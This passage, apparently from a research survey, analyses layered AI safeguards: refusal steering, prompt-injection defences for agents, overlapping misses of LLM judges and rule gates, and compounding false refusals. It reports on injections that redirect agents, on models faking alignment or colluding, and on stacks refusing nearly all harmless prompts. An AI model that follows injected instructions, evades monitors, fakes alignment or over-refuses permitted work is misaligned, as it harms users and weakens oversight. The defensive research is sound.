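Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the prompts so that each model, without steering, handled exactly half of each kind correctly. When steered with a direction taken from safety refusals, Gemma refused every prompt, harmful or harmless. Across 11 directions and three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, close to the 50% they got without steering. Changing the direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, from moral objections to statements that the model did not understand.

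A sparse autoencoder offers finer control because it breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and a researcher can choose which ones to steer with. Joad and colleagues steered with the ten features most associated with each kind of refusal, and the trade-off was much the same. The best result on Gemma was 56% correct. In the worst case on Llama, steering with features for refusing to assist with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. These tests used strong steering, and weaker steering would cause fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

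Safety prompts and further safety training can both work mostly by making a model refuse more of everything, rather than by helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in small models that process both images and text, in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*. On one test set, further training raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 14% to 50%, but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 97% to 88%. Combining safety prompts with training increased safety but reduced helpfulness further. Pairing either with a method that rewrites the request gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness, which suggests choosing layers that work in different ways.

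Conditional steering tries to avoid side effects on ordinary requests by acting only on suspicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several versions, including SafeSwitch, which steers only when a probe detects a problem. An attack gets through if the probe misses it, or if the probe flags it but steering fails to produce a refusal. If the probe missed 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and steering failed on 10% of those it flagged, 28% would get through. If the probe blocked requests outright, only 20% would. A developer who already blocks requests with that probe therefore gains no protection by also using it to trigger steering. Steering instead of blocking helps harmless users, who may still get an answer after a false alarm.

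Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the on-off trigger with a matrix Δ, so that the steering depends on the activations themselves:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues first collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. They then restrict Δ to these directions, which makes Δh close to zero for harmless prompts, and fit it so that Δh is close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. They report that this resisted jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods and largely preserved the model's abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a paper from a competing group, tested the method and found a worse trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and preserving abilities, especially on Qwen 2.5 7B. Like a probe, the method depends on attacks producing different activations from harmless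 prompts, so an attack that makes the two look alike could defeat both.

Always-on steering can interfere less with harmless tasks when it covers only untrusted text. Russinovich steered a model by a fixed amount only while it read the results of an agent's tools. Across five open models, the success rate of attacks on a standard agent benchmark fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the agents completed 93–100% as many harmless tasks as they did without steering. On one model, an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions against the live agent succeeded in 17.5% of cases, down from 67.3%.

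Steering still lowers performance when the model has to reason about the steered text. On one model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions placed inside such text fell by 10.8 percentage points, and compliance with formatting and similar instructions fell by 15.2 points, while school mathematics was unaffected. Some random directions of the same size harmed ordinary tasks more than the chosen one did, so much of the harm probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

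Steering a model for purposes other than safety can weaken its safety training. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks when they were steered to refuse fewer harmless requests or to write answers in a structured data format. Simple steering of refusal also becomes unreliable when a model works through a chain of thought, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

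### Steering, training and filters against the same attacks

No published study appears to report how often steering and a classifier miss the same input. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared steering methods and probes on the same prompts, but Mitra announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code left the empirical results unsupported.

Russinovich's comparison is the nearest substitute. He ran steering and several text filters on the same set of agent episodes, each containing a hidden instruction. In some episodes, the user had delegated authority to the retrieved material, for instance by telling the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Obeying the attacker in those episodes is arguably what the user asked for. The counts below are for gpt-oss-20b and are calculated from his published rates, which imply 176 scored episodes, 36 of them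 with delegated authority.

| Defence | Successful attacks without delegated authority | Successful attacks with delegated authority | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 26 | 100% |
| Steering | 0 | 16 | 91% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 21 | 15 | 100% |
| DeBERTa filter | 4 | 2 | 47% |
| PIGuard filter | 1 | 1 | 58% |

Steering stopped all 21 of the attacks without delegated authority that PromptGuard-2 missed. In the 36 episodes with delegated authority, steering missed 16 attacks and PromptGuard-2 missed 15, but the totals don't show how many of these were the same attacks, which could be any number from 0 to 15. The joint miss rate is therefore between 0% and 8.5%, compared with 1.9% if the misses were independent, and phi is between −0.16 and 0.57. Outcomes for each episode would show how many misses overlapped, although running both defences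 together could change how the agent behaves. PromptGuard-2 would probably add less against an adaptive attacker, which succeeded nearly as often with the filter in place as without any defence.

Russinovich also compared steering with SecAlign, a method that retrains the model to ignore injected instructions. In an earlier test of 180 episodes, 62 attacks succeeded on the undefended model, 12 on the steered model and nine on the retrained one. Every attack that succeeded against either defence involved delegated authority, so training and steering shared a weakness here, though they may not have failed in the same episodes. This is probably because both teach or push the model to treat retrieved text as information, and neither can detect whether the user meant to authorise it. A rule that tracks where each value came from might suit that problem better.

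The two defences differed on another kind of attack, in which the agent uses the right tool but takes one detail from the attacker, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack on each of 18 cases. At least one wording worked in 13 cases with steering but in only one case with the retrained model, whose training had included similar wordings. Probe results partly explain the difference. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the attack would succeed no better than chance (AUROC 0.53), while probes at the point where the model wrote the altered detail reached 0.82 to 0.90. The model tended to quote the attacker's sentence in its reasoning and adopt it later, so a probe and a steering method that both act on the incoming text would miss this attack for the same reason.

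Guard models and probes can have nearly opposite strengths. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares them on 105,000 samples, at thresholds where the guard model wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts and the probe 3.7%. The guard model caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests and the probe 64.7%. But the probe caught 30.6 percentage points more of the jailbreaks and 25.7 points more of the instructions hidden in other text. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts a low or even negative correlation between the failures of such a pair over a mixture of attacks. Within a single category, the two could miss the same prompts, and the published rates don't measure how often they do.

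### Seven alignment techniques and the conditions they share

Dung and Mai approach shared failures by reasoning about techniques instead of testing them. They are concerned with highly capable AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, rather than with users who write jailbreaks. Their analysis covers seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
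- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, the form of steering that adds or removes concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own;
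- iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results.

They then ask which of these might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | AI debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, AI debate | Scientist AI |
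| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, AI debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, AI debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, AI debate | |
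| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure conditions, and RLHF has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' reliance on the usual pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Representation engineering has only two failure conditions, both shared with RLHF. It shares just one with AI debate, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two. They are less favourable to some techniques in their discussion than in the table. They write that Scientist AI might fail at very high capability levels, for instance because it could start to pursue goals after all, and that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.

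These entries are conceptual judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory and uncertain. A yes-or-no entry does not show how likely a condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can calculate phi from the table. Two techniques that share only one failure condition could still nearly always fail together if that condition caused most failures. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and other controls around the model, so their analysis does not compare training with external classifiers.

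Experiments can test one entry, the claim that cost is no obstacle to representation engineering. Dung and Mai call it cheap and see no evidence that it significantly reduces performance. Joad and colleagues found otherwise for strong steering towards refusal, which made models refuse nearly everything. Sheng and colleagues consider such indiscriminate steering infeasible for real products. With Russinovich's more limited steering, losses ranged from nothing to 7% on harmless tasks and were larger in some kinds of reasoning. A developer might well accept those losses, and Anthropic has reportedly steered a small share of its traffic. The claim is therefore defensible for narrow or conditional steering, but not for representation engineering in general.

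## Do several language-model judges add more than one, and do fixed rules help?

A guard model doesn't share the protected model's weights, but two guard models may still resemble each other. This matters for AI agents, because developers often check each proposed action with several gates, including fixed rules and language-model judges. In Yang's study of such gates, two of the judges missed many of the same actions. A layer of fixed rules mostly missed different actions from the judges.

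### Rules and judges on the same 1,119 actions

Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud accounts. Of these, 560 are labelled as actions a gate should block, 379 as actions it should allow and 180 as actions it should warn about. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes the open-source program that supplied the rules. The version tested has 174 rules, each looking for a pattern in the text of the proposed action, such as a command that deletes a whole disk.

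The judges were three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and a model recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They received each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The study did not test attackers who adapted to the gates, and Yang points out that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

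The two judges, Haiku and Opus, missed the same 5.2% of the dangerous actions (29 of 560), nearly five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only 1.3% (seven actions), close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Replacing Haiku with the less accurate rules therefore cut joint misses by three-quarters.

### How many independent layers is a pair worth?

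Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, n independent layers that each miss a share g of harmful actions would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate J and solving for n gives:

n = ln J / ln g

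| Pair | Miss rates alone | Geometric mean, g | Joint miss rate, J | Equivalent layers, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 11.9% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The two judges provide about as much protection as one and a third independent layers. The rules and Opus are worth slightly more than two, because slightly fewer actions got past both than would have if their misses were independent. When Yang counted actions sent to a person as misses, the six pairs of judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09.

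The formula can give a value above 1 even when the layers' misses overlap completely. In the earlier example, where the layers miss 5% and 20%, J is 5% and g is 10%, so the formula gives 1.3 layers, although the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair, which was 1.02 to 1.17 for the judges and 1.01 to 1.09 for the rules with a judge. Opus and Sonnet were worth 1.22 layers with a minimum of 1.15, so their misses overlapped almost as much as their miss rates allowed.

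Adding more judges helped only modestly. All four together were worth 1.65 layers, and adding the fixed rules raised this to 2.77. The 2.77 figure is imprecise because only two actions got past all five layers.

The pattern was more stable than the individual miss rates. Yang found that an older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions, and later repeated the tests with the versions of the three Claude models held fixed. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mainly because the repeat used Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5. But pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

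### Judges from different companies

Pairing judges from different companies, which might reduce shared failures, gave no clear advantage in Yang's tests. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts were gathered earlier, with few records of how this was done. Yang then tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions and recorded every call. Pairing it with the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules gave 1.83.

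Larger studies of ordinary questions also find that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions and 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

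Sharing a developer explained only some of this agreement. In the group of 71, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5 points. In the group of 349, a shared company and a shared base architecture each added about 7 points.

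These percentages can't be used as estimates of phi for safeguards. They describe which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong. Two gates that both let a harmful action through have already made the same mistake, so the relevant measure for a stack is how often both are wrong at once.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models agree than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Replacing two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore reduce each judge's misses but increase the share of misses they have in common.

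Recent frontier models fit that trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across a wider set of six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

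Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for some of this. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and two judges each made independent mistakes on 4% of cases. Both judges would then count as wrong on nearly all the mislabelled cases, and phi would be about 0.46 even though they shared no weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation in their main group of weaker judges, but a few wrong labels matter more when judges make few mistakes of their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the three frontier judges were right only 71% of the time, and their errors were still correlated at 0.60.

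It's also unclear how much of the correlation comes from some cases being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software versions. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which other layers are used to measure difficulty and how referrals to a person are counted. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by weaker models, the correlation between frontier models on the first dataset hardly changed. But the cases that are hard for weak models may not be hard for strong ones, so this result doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause.

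Combining strong and weak models made the judges' errors more independent. On the first dataset, the correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight judge averaged only 0.07. But a majority vote of the three frontier judges from different companies was more accurate (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of 11 (91.5%), because the weaker judges were wrong much more often. On the safety dataset, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

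A majority vote can also waste the best judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges, with an average phi of φ between their errors, as:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

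With nine judges and a phi of 0.39, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same phi could not raise that above about 2.6. This figure describes how much averaging the votes reduces uncertainty, while Yang's is based on how often every judge fails at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which Yang's formula converts to about 2.6 layers. The same judges can therefore provide different amounts of protection in a veto stack than in a majority vote.

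Developers may be able to find models with different weaknesses without testing them on dangerous actions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well pairs of models' answers compressed together, using 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Texts that share structure take less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of the result that answer length and character frequency would explain.

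Pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups of five models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose models were equally accurate. The diverse groups had only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong, and this figure is more relevant to a veto stack. Nobody has shown that the method works for judges of harmful actions.

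### How independent are the rules?

A text pattern uses no training data or language model, so there is some reason to expect it to fail on different cases than a language-model judge does. Ghanem doubts that a second vendor's model adds independence, and argues that fixed checks differ in kind from learned ones, but only for the faults they cover.

The rules missed a far larger share of dangerous actions outside the material used to develop them. Yang's actions came from three collections, all from the AgentTrust project, which had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules to fill gaps it found in another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of these two, but 53% in the third, a held-out collection about cloud accounts, software supply chains and similar subjects. The overall miss rate of 13.4% therefore depends heavily on the share of actions from each collection.

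The mixture also makes the rules look more independent of the judges. The rules did worst on the held-out collection, where the Claude judges missed fewer actions than elsewhere. This lowers the correlation, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, but the advantage disappears within a single collection. For the rules with each judge, the odds ratio, which is 1 when two layers' misses are unrelated, ranged from 0.72 to 2.19 when Yang pooled the collections, but from 1.74 to 3.96 when actions were compared within the same collection. None of these associations was statistically significant. For pairs of judges, the within-collection odds ratios were much higher, from 7 to 43.

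Failing to detect a correlation also doesn't show that there is none. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang decided to call a pair independent only if the plausible range for its odds ratio fell entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs met this standard. For instance, the range for the rules and GPT-5.5 was 0.31 to 10, because they had only two misses in common. A looser test classified all four pairs as independent, but it did the same for two judges whose misses were clearly correlated, so Yang discarded it.

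The rules and judges missed more of the same cases on another team's data. RedCode is a collection of risky code that includes 598 distinct shell scripts, and Yang analysed the 558 that all three Claude models had judged. The rules missed 77% of these scripts, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 means that misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means that they are independent, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' than the judges' did with each other, but a developer who assumed that rules and judges failed independently would have overestimated their combined protection.

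In a follow-up report, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang describes text-pattern rules as fast and precise on the threats they were written for, and says they need little compute, but argues that they have a limitation that writing more rules cannot overcome. A rule can instead check the state of the system. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes four fixed gates that allow or reject a proposed action after examining both the action and the current contents of a database. One of them, which checks whether a cancellation is permitted, accounts for most of the improvement in the agent's performance. Yang tested only text patterns, so the near-independence found in those tests may not extend to such gates.

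Fixed gates can also fail through ordinary software errors. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, an action goes ahead if the gate checking it crashes, which avoids blocking harmless work. AgentTrust instead sends the action to a person, so a crash doesn't silently remove a layer.

### A better layer can add nothing

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to its added coverage, meaning the harmful cases it catches that the existing stack misses. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 32 got past all three Claude judges, counting actions sent to a person as misses. The table shows how many of those 32 each possible addition caught.

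| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Miss rate alone | Added coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Standard rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| Standard rules with an extra cloud pack | 11.1% | 28 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 missed fewer actions than the standard rules but added less than half as much coverage. The rules had an even greater advantage when GPT-5.5 was already one of the three judges, catching 17 to 22 of the remaining misses, while a fourth judge caught at most six.

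The cloud pack, an extra set of rules for cloud services, cut the rules' own miss rate by 20% but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. In the held-out collection, all four judges already blocked every dangerous action that the pack newly caught. A developer who tested only the rules would have seen a clear improvement, even though the stack still missed the same actions.

The pack also made the rules look less independent of Sonnet. In the held-out collection, phi between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.27, although the number of joint misses didn't change. Phi rose because the pack removed misses that only the rules made, which left shared misses as a larger proportion of the remainder. The rise is therefore not a reason to reject the pack, though these results give no reason to add it either.

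This result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so extra rules may well help elsewhere. A different mechanism is not enough to make a layer useful. The list of 50 patterns also works differently from the judges, but it caught only two of the 32 actions.

### Does sending an action to a person count as a catch?

A judge that is unsure can refer an action to a person. Referring a dangerous action helps only if the person reviews it and stops it. Yang had no data on human reviewers and therefore calculated every main result twice, once counting these referrals as catches and once not counting them.

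Whether referrals counted as catches or misses mattered most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges referred between two and 17, and the rules referred three. GPT-5.5's miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of the four judges, when referrals counted as catches, and 9.8%, close to the others, when they counted as misses. Five conclusions changed with the scoring, and all five were more favorable to GPT-5.5 when referrals counted as catches. For example, its misses then seemed less correlated with those of the other judges, and it seemed to add 21 catches to those of the three Claude judges, although eight of the 21 were only referrals.

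Evidence from programmers suggests that referring a dangerous action to a person shouldn't count as fully catching it, because people approve requests too readily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous actions people miss. But in a study Anthropic ran, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands disguised as routine requests.

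If reviewers caught the same share of GPT-5.5's 47 referrals, they would stop about six, and the combined miss rate would be about 8.7%, much closer to the figure that counts referrals as misses. Reviewers who handle only a few suspicious actions might do better, since the testers' catch rate fell to around 5% after 50 or more requests. A developer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping known dangerous actions into the review queue and counting how many they stop.

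## How do false refusals add up across layers?

In a veto stack, a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. If the first layer wrongly refuses a share f₁ of harmless requests, the second f₂ and so on, and the layers err independently, the stack's false-refusal rate is:

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If five layers each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and their refusals are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If all five refuse the same requests, the total is only 1%. The highest possible total is 5%, which occurs when no two layers refuse the same request. At low refusal rates, independence is therefore almost the worst case for harmless users.

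A false refusal rate of 4.9% matters more when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the stack wrongly refuses about 490 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even if it catches every attack, only about one refusal in 491 is correct. If every layer wrongly refused the same harmless requests, there would be about 100 false refusals per harmful request.

The formula also applies when one layer checks many requests. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 has a 4.9% chance of interrupting a session of 50 harmless requests, if its errors are independent. A per-session rate, such as the under 5% that Anthropic gave at the launch of Claude Fable 5, can therefore come from a much lower per-request rate.

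### The assembled stack refused more than its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for the seven safeguards they put around Vicuna. They used the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful enough to make models refuse.

| Safeguard or stack | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% | 16% |
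| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one safeguard in separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted if the safeguards refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

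In the separate tests, the safeguards refused many of the same JailbreakBench prompts, so together they refused 60% of the prompts instead of the 81% predicted if their refusals were independent. Part of this overlap comes from the model. Vicuna declines eight of the 100 prompts without any safeguard, and the 81% figure counts those refusals seven times, once for each safeguard. If every safeguard kept those eight refusals and added its own independently, the total would be about 68%. The safeguards' added refusals therefore overlapped only a little more than chance would predict.

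The assembled stack refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both change how the model answers. The model might answer a harmless question with either layer alone, but with both, it could refuse most of the aggregator's altered copies of the question. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that the other layers have changed, but this is harder to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the raw prompt before the priming text is added.

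On OR-Bench, the assembled stack refused 398 of the 400 prompts. The priming prompt alone refused 86%, so this one layer accounted for most of the refusals.

A layer's false-refusal rate can be a poor guide to how many false refusals it adds to a stack, just as its miss rate can be a poor guide to the coverage it adds. The guard model alone falsely refused 26 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts, but removing it from the stack lowered false refusals only from 83 to 82. It also provided nearly all the protection against the recombining attacker. A developer who started with the guard model and added the other six layers would raise false refusals from 26% to 83%. Attack success would fall from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be chance.

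On Llama-2, none of the 300 attack attempts on the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts. A program that refused everything would have had the same scores on these tests. Llama-2 alone had already refused half of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and 88% of those from OR-Bench.

### A threshold set on one kind of text

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench sample.

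A threshold gives the intended false-refusal rate only on text whose scores are distributed like those used to set it. If the scores in both collections followed bell curves of the same width, a rise of 1.7 standard deviations in the average would increase the false-refusal rate from 1% to 26%. The shift also differs between safeguards. The early-layer probe, with the same 1% target, blocked 7% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 1% of the OR-Bench sample, so a developer cannot correct for the shift by multiplying every rate by the same factor.

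Both benchmarks use prompts chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, so the stack's 83% and 99.5% are not estimates for ordinary traffic. On general instructions, the four safeguards with thresholds would together block about 1% to 4%, depending on how much they overlap. The other three layers and the model's own refusals would add to that.

The average false refusal rate can be acceptable even when one group of users has a much higher rate. Suppose five independent layers each refuse 1% of all harmless requests but 10% of those from toxicologists, whose questions often mention poisons. Together, the layers would refuse 41% of the toxicologists' harmless requests. A developer would hardly notice this in the overall rate if few users were toxicologists.

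### Four memory defences on ordinary conversations

Stacking layers adds few false refusals if the layers rarely fire on harmless text. *The Price of Safety*, a September 2026 study, measured this for its four defences against false entries in an agent's memory. The researcher ran them on five long, harmless conversations with 255 questions about their contents, and repeated each test three times. One defence looked for eight typical injection phrases, and another blocked text that did not come from the user. The third asked a language model whether each turn of the conversation was suspicious. The fourth, called a reranker, asked the model whether to trust each memory the agent had retrieved.

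| Defence | Items wrongly blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Source check | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Suspicion check | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% |

The four defences together added as many tokens as the sum of what each added alone. Accuracy did not measurably fall with any single defence or with all four. But the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, and the source check could never have fired because the conversations did not record where their text came from.

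The reranker's 2.2% error rate applied to each of the ten memories the agent retrieved per question. If the errors were independent, about 20% of questions would lose at least one memory. The actual figure was 14.9%, because errors tended to fall on the same questions. An outside reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found that 26 were relevant to the question and had been dropped without good reason. Only three of these losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown almost nothing about how often the reranker withheld useful information.

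The four-layer stack shows that false alarms don't necessarily compound, but only for traffic that rarely triggers the defences. The suspicion check blocked the same three turns in every run, so the layers had little opportunity to interfere with each other.

### Pooling scores instead of letting every layer veto

A developer can keep several layers without letting each one block requests on its own. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots and models its false refusals using assumed rather than measured rates of 0% to 3.5% per layer. If the layers erred independently and each could block a request, the system would refuse 7.8% of harmless requests. Patil considers this unacceptable for public services and instead has three of the layers add to a shared risk score, which blocks a request only when it gets high enough. Assuming that 30% of flags lead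 to a block, the modelled rate falls to about 2.6%. It would be 1.2% if 10% of flags led to a block and 4.0% if half did.

Patil also simulated four of the layers. They flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations, almost twice the 7.3% expected from the assumed rates for those four, mainly because the layer that judges meaning raised far more false alarms than assumed. Requiring corroboration before blocking, such as a second flag from that layer in a later turn, cut the rate to 2.9%. Patil's comparison with other systems pairs this 2.9% with a 72.9% detection rate measured without the corroboration rule. The two figures therefore come from different configurations, and the rule could lower detection by letting through attacks that only one layer flags.

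Whether pooling helps depends on how attacks affect the scores. Suppose two layers give harmless requests independent scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can block a request when either score is too high or when their sum is too high. For each method, the developer sets the thresholds to refuse 1% of harmless requests. The table shows the share of attacks each method would miss.

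| How an attack changes the scores | Separate vetoes | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raises both by 2 | 51% | 31% |
| Raises one by 4 and leaves the other unchanged | 8% | 31% |

Pooling the layers' scores works better than separate vetoes when an attack looks mildly suspicious to both layers, but worse when it looks very suspicious to one and harmless to the other. Developers have the second case in mind when they choose layers with different strengths. With pooling, an attacker might also lower one layer's score enough to cancel the other layer's alarm. A developer could limit this by capping how much any layer can lower the total, or by keeping a veto for very high scores.

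Majority voting is a cruder form of pooling. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses a majority vote among several classifiers, which read activations from different layers of the network, to reduce false refusals in models that handle both images and text. If five independent classifiers each refuse 1% of harmless requests and miss 10% of attacks, a majority vote refuses only 0.001% of harmless requests, compared with 4.9% when any one classifier can block a request. But it misses 0.86% of attacks instead of 0.001%.

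Another option is to let borderline requests through to the model and check the answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tried this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement. They placed it around a small open model and tested it on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, and 720 harmful prompts.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
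|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter, with borderline prompts decided by their answers | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Adding a check on answers let through harmless questions, such as "What is suicide?", that the input filter had blocked. But most of the gain came from blocking fewer prompts at the input. The answer check stopped seven of the 36 answers to borderline harmful prompts and six of the 43 answers to borderline harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two groups. It was given only the answer, not the question, which may have made the task harder. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the simple input filter to the same false-refusal budget, the two-stage arrangement had only a modest advantage, which did not hold consistently on prompts not used for tuning.

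### Who gets refused by mistake in deployed systems?

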